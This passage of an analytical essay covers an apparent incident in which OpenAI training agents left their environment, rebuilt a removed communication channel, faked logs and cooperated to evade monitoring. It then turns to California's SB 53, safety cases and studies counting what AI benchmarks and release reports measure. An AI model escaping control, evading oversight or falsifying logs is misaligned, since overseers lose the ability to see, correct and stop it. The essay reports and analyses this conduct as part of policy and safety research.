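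The sceptic can also point out that people stopped the agents. Hugging Face shut them out and OpenAI deactivated the prototype, so OpenAI seems to have regained control within days.

What happened before that is harder to explain. OpenAI removed the agents' means of communicating, and a model rebuilt it. Agents faked logs that staff might have relied on. For a time, OpenAI didn't know there was anything to shut down, and being able to switch off a model doesn't help much if you don't know what it is doing. "Partial and temporary loss of control" seems a fair description.

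The security failures were real too. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that OpenAI had seen red flags and "continued business as usual". Küsters now sees the case as an organisational failure as well as an example of models pursuing a score by any available means. OpenAI can blame security failures for the incident, but it still has to deal with the models' behaviour.

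The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the environment was easy to leave, better engineering might be enough. If leaving it was very hard, or if the models would have behaved the same way under ordinary instructions, companies may have to change how they train models. Arnold and Llerena list questions that would help decide which explanation is right, such as how strong the isolation was, what instructions the models had, how much these models differed from public ones, and how long OpenAI took to notice. The short statement that SB 53 requires would not answer most of them. There is little reason to wait for an answer before requiring a company to report, since the report is supposed to help provide one.

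### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed defining these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

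The word "could" is an improvement because nobody would have to wait for an injury, and the definition would clearly have covered the July incident. But the definition protects only outsiders who have confidential information. It would probably not cover agents that cooperated to evade OpenAI's own monitoring and never left its network. It would probably not cover the takeover of the German wiki either, unless the wiki contained something confidential.

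OpenAI's motives drew some suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that expensive safety rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't afford such costs. The objection is fairly weak under SB 53 as it stands, because the law covers only developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its demanding duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Kimura also accepted that the rules might be needed even if OpenAI benefited from them.

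In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* went further, calling on governments to require developers, and the businesses that run or use their models, to secure the systems they control.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI also proposed safety cases, which don't depend on either injury or release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the method is already common in aviation and nuclear power. With a safety case, the company has to show in advance that an activity is safe enough, whereas SB 53's incident rules only require it to report that something has gone badly wrong.

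OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

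A safety case for a training run might claim that no agent will reach an outside system. The company would have to support this with separate claims, each with its own evidence:

- The environment is secure. Specialists spent two weeks trying to get out of it and failed.
- Staff would notice an escape. They staged 200 escapes, and the monitoring caught 196 within ten minutes.
- Staff could stop the run. They practised doing so, and it took three minutes.

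A reviewer who knew about the July incident would ask whether these claims could fail together. Agents that can leave an environment may also be able to alter the logs that the monitoring depends on, so monitoring that catches escapes staged by humans might not catch escapes by agents. The reviewer would also ask what happens if one of the claims proves false during the run. OpenAI's agents resumed cooperating within two days of a fix, which suggests that a company should have to revise its case before continuing.

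The idea has the same weakness as Anthropic's "strong argument" if the company that wants to train the model also judges the case. Developers are also under pressure not to stop. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But a Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that a company such as xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, so the company no longer treated release as the point where the risk begins, at least in writing.

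### California's proposals for 2027

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also asked for advice on outside evaluators and on a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would let the state limit AI that designs its own successors without human input, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals deal with both gaps exposed in July, since they would apply before release and before an injury. They also call for baseline standards for all AI companies, which makes Kimura's worry about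 small competitors more serious than it was under SB 53.

None of these recommendations is law yet. Newsom has signed two related bills, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI and the other a state register of AI auditors. The bills may make future reports more reliable, but they don't change what companies have to report. Several safety groups urged Newsom to act before leaving office. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New York and Illinois will start applying California's existing definition in January, the same month California's legislators begin to debate replacing it.

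## What benchmarks, release reports and research papers cover

Researchers can measure loss of control before it injures anyone, but only if tests for it exist and somebody runs them. Several groups have reviewed large collections of benchmarks, company reports and papers to count which harms they cover. Their results seem to conflict. One group found more than 50,000 benchmark questions about bias and none about models copying themselves. Another found no evaluation of bias in two-thirds of the reports developers publish with new models.

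### 194,955 questions from six benchmarks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, counted the benchmark questions that test the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They picked five benchmarks from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using in public documents. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer collection of very hard questions, to see whether it covered more of the Code's risks. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with any of the capabilities and propensities it tested, and a question could get several labels.

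The most common label was the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state false information as fact:

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Labelled as hallucination | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 88,648 | 77% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 4,018 | 7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 10,962 | 9,094 | 83% |
| Big Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | 6,511 | 2,330 | 36% |
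| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 2,500 | 1,852 | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 738 | 93% |
| Average of the six shares | | | | 61.6% |

The average gives every benchmark the same weight, so 790 questions in TruthfulQA count as much as 115,700 in MMLU. Pooling all the questions would have given about 55%. Pooling makes a bigger difference for discriminatory bias, raising its share from 17.2% to 29%, because nearly all the bias questions come from BBQ. Unreliable performance averaged 31.2%. Prandi and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the relevant questions, but their published counts match them only as shares of all questions.

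No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Seventeen covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 31 covered cyberattacks and 5 covered autonomy.

Even the subjects that seem well covered are covered less well than they appear. Wrong answers on the MMLU exam counted as hallucinations, although the model may not have known the answer. Most of the roughly 800 questions on misalignment tested knowledge of ethical theories, and a badly misaligned model could answer those correctly.

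To check the labels, experts classified 597 of the questions themselves. Prandi and colleagues compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.75 means agreement in 87.5% of cases. Agreement is good overall, but these scores are weak evidence of how well Gemini applies rare labels. If only 17 questions in the collection concern weapons, there is about a 95% chance that the experts' sample contained none of them.

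At least one result looks like a labelling error. Gemini labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing whether a model tends to use its abilities in harmful ways, and gave that label to no questions in the other five benchmarks. It also gave the hallucination label to exactly 1,852 questions in that exam. It's hard to see how difficult expert questions could test a model's tendency to do harm.

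The bigger weakness is the choice of benchmarks. All six are question-and-answer tests, which are a poor way to find out whether a model would copy itself to another computer. None is a dedicated test of dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out one such test, SecureBio, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The researchers also left out the more specialised work of evaluators such as METR, arguing that it was not part of standard public reporting.

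The paper's conclusion that these six benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance with the Code is well supported. But its broader claim that developers are "flying blind" isn't, because Britain's testing institute had published results from its tests of hacking, chemistry and biology more than a year earlier.

### A dashboard for the Code's four risks

By September 2026, there were enough public tests of these dangers to build a dashboard from them. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They then tested 18 models.

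Models may have seen public benchmarks during training, so the researchers also reworded each item and placed it in an invented workplace scenario with documents and earlier messages. The dashboard shows either a model's average score over these new versions or a worst-case score, which uses only its lowest result on each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages, on a 100-point scale. Judged by their averages alone, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B seem equally safe, at about 72 each, but their worst-case scores were 50 and 36.

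Readers can also choose to mark a model down for being capable:

score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

If *w* is 0, only the model's behaviour counts. If *w* is 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 65 gets 53, while a model with a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 20 gets 69. Penalising capability makes sense to someone worried about catastrophes, because a more capable model can do more damage when it behaves badly. In a discrimination test, there would be little reason to take points off a hiring model for being good at mathematics.

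Some of the evidence behind the dashboard is still limited. One person checked 96 pairs of original and altered items and judged that the altered item still tested the same harm in 83% of them. For manipulation the figure was only 67%, so some of the drop in manipulation scores may come from altered items that test something different. Of 21 users surveyed, 20 said they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

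That second question matters because the dashboard has no category for discrimination or privacy, so a model that rejects job applicants because of their names could still get an A+.

### What developers report when they release a model

Reuel and colleagues started from social impacts instead. They collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models, such as system cards and technical papers, and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, giving 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a test described in enough detail to understand it properly.

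| Social impact | Release reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of people who label data or moderate content | 92% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The comparison is a little unfair to developers because Reuel and colleagues found the outside work by searching for these seven subjects. A paper on bias would therefore not score 0 for bias, while a developer got a 0 for every subject it skipped. Based on their figures, the 61 release reports that covered bias averaged about 2.1 on that subject. Much of the gap therefore comes from developers reporting nothing on a subject, and less from vague reporting.

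The scores also measure only how fully somebody described a test. A detailed account of a badly designed bias test could score 3.

Reporting became less detailed over time. Averages calculated from the quarterly results fell from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025 for environmental costs, and from 0.9 to 0.6 for bias. This may partly reflect a change in who was releasing models, since the 2022 figures cover only 17 releases. But individual companies also reported less. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Bias reporting didn't decline steadily, and its average rose to 1.1 in the last quarter, which had 11 releases.

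The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One said bias was not a priority and that, "given the current political climate", the company downplayed it. Another thought companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact because they didn't want to look bad. Others said they lacked staff or good methods. Ten people can't represent the industry, and response rates were much lower outside Europe and North America. But employees have little reason to invent an unflattering explanation for their own company.

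### What conference papers study

For *Whose Safety?*, a study of academic research, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They had a language model sort the papers into AI ethics, AI safety, reliability, and everything else, then examined the ethics and safety papers more closely.

Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics at 6.0%. The two fields used different evidence:

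| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from study participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Study deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm that AI does to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

The last row is hard to interpret because each paper could belong to only one class. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harm that AI does to people and groups. They classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. A paper that tested both jailbreaks and racial bias had to go in either ethics or safety. The safety class therefore excludes many of the papers most likely to mention harm to people.

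The ethics class contains 690 papers mainly about stereotypes and social bias. If all of them mentioned harm to people and were moved to safety, the safety figure would rise from 11% to about 33%, and the ethics figure would fall to about 73%. The rule could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

A mention of catastrophic risk did not count as a mention of social harm on its own, so a paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could appear in the table as one that doesn't mention harm to people. Most safety papers were not about catastrophes, however. Interpretability, red-teaming and training methods made up 72% of them, and only 28 papers in six years were mainly about scheming, control, biological risk or tests of dangerous capabilities. The count of 28 would probably be higher if it included workshops, company reports and the conferences' separate benchmark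 tracks.

Silva and Oduro knew that their rule would push research on race into the ethics class, so they also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm, regardless of how the paper was classified. Only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others had found that safety measures themselves cause discrimination. For example, filters for toxic language can harm people who write in African American English. An engineer who counts only the hateful posts a filter catches would miss this harm and consider the filter a success.

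The paper argues that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Its data fit that view, but abstracts can't show why researchers chose their subjects. Labelling errors are also possible. When a second AI model repeated the labelling, its agreement with the first (kappa) was 0.70 on whether an abstract mentioned social harm, but only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was an important enough goal for a paper to stay in the study.

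Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also tend to collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of the ties between authors stayed within one field. If authors had chosen collaborators regardless of field, the figure would have been about half.

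Roytburg and Miller found that the most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics research. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from a few people writing many papers rather than from a fragile connection between the two fields.

The 83.1% figure also understates how much the fields overlap. By Roytburg and Miller's keywords, 51% of authors with at least two papers had written in both fields. Safety researchers may read and cite ethics work without writing any, which a map of co-authors wouldn't show. The labels are uncertain too. Some papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled safety were in Silva and Oduro's collection, but Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27% of these as safety and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning.

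### The definition of harm inside each count

The counts differ on bias partly because they measure different things. Any developer can run BBQ's 58,492 questions, but none has to run them or publish the score. Bias can therefore make up a large share of public benchmarks and a small share of release reports.

Each group of researchers also began with its own idea of which harms belong on the list.

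| Count | List of harms | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prandi and colleagues | The EU Code's capabilities and propensities | Privacy as a category, environmental costs, working conditions |
| Emmerson and colleagues | The Code's four specified risks | Discrimination and privacy as categories |
| Reuel and colleagues | Seven social impacts | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Silva and Oduro | Ethics or safety, one class per paper | Catastrophic risk as a harm to people |

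Reuel and colleagues found reports by METR, Apollo Research and the British institute but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. That was reasonable for a study of social impacts. But the 0.77 is not evidence that developers test for weapons more carefully than for bias, because the study never scored their weapons tests.

Prandi and colleagues used a list of 13 capabilities, one fewer than the final Code. The list omits the capability covering serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights, so their count had no label for it. They also treated hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, and so calculated that 88.2% of the questions were relevant to manipulation and 0.4% to loss of control. Most of the questions in that 88.2% are ordinary exam questions. A different but equally defensible list of components could make manipulation look almost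 untested.

### Cost, customers and funders

People may test some harms more than others because of how they define harm, but also because some tests are cheap to automate, because customers or laws demand them, or because somebody will pay for the research.

There is good evidence that convenience affects how people test. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed covered only risks that researchers already understood, typically with fixed prompts. They describe such prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". Only two benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguished more severe from less severe harm. Silva and Oduro found a similar pattern even in ethics, where more than two-thirds of papers used automated metrics and fewer than 5% audited a system.

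Cost is much less convincing as an explanation for which harms people choose to measure. A developer can run BBQ for little more than the cost of computer time, yet two-thirds of release reports contained no bias evaluation. Developers already know how much electricity they use for training, and more of them used to publish it. Meanwhile, companies pay for expert red-teaming and trials with novices to study biological weapons, among the most expensive tests anyone runs. Cost could still explain the lack of bias evaluations if cheap tests aren't very informative and good ones are expensive. One interviewee did say that bias depends heavily on context and that there were no evaluations for it.

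Commercial pressure explains more of what developers publish. A developer's employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption or affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said business customers worry less about bias than about toxic output, which could embarrass them. This matches the table of release reports, where sensitive content is the subject developers skip least often.

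Legal pressure works less predictably. Privacy has some of the strictest laws of any subject on the list, but 83% of release reports had no privacy evaluation. Privacy law requires a company to have a legal basis for using people's data, not to publish a test score. Laws seem to have a clearer effect when they name the test or the risk. New York employers calculate impact ratios because Local Law 144 requires them to, and OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published frameworks when it set out how it would meet the EU Code. Fear of lawsuits can instead lead a company to keep a bad result private.

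Readers can't tell from these release reports whether a company didn't test for bias or tested for it and didn't report it. An employee who says the company downplays bias could mean either.

Funding is the hardest explanation to test, because none of these studies recorded who paid for the work. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding streams as one cause of the divide, but they measured only co-authorship. Reuel and colleagues compared types of organisation and found that release reports averaged 0.77 for academic developers, 0.56 for companies and nonprofits, and 0.36 for government developers. The academic figure comes from just eight releases, however. Future researchers could test this explanation better by collecting the funding statements that many papers already contain.

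Even with that information, it would be difficult to separate the funder's influence from that of the definition of harm. Suppose a foundation that fears pandemics pays a biologist with the same fear to test whether models help with viruses. The biologist uses multiple-choice questions because they are cheap, and a developer publishes the score because the EU Code requires the developer to assess biological risk. Funding, the definition of harm, cost and regulation would all help explain the result, and counting it as one more biology benchmark would not separate them.

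Cases in which only one thing changes are more useful. Britain's testing institute already had government funding and its own bias test when ministers told it not to focus on bias. It has been silent on the subject since then, and neither a new funder nor a higher cost can explain that, although it was already losing interest beforehand. In the United States, CAISI's tests also changed soon after its instructions defined foreign AI as a danger in itself.

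The EU may provide a better test. The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, after Reuel and colleagues had finished collecting reports. A new study could repeat their count and compare companies that signed the Code with those that refused, such as Meta, before and after that date. It would need to add the weapons and loss-of-control tests that the original study left out, and it would still cover only what companies publish.
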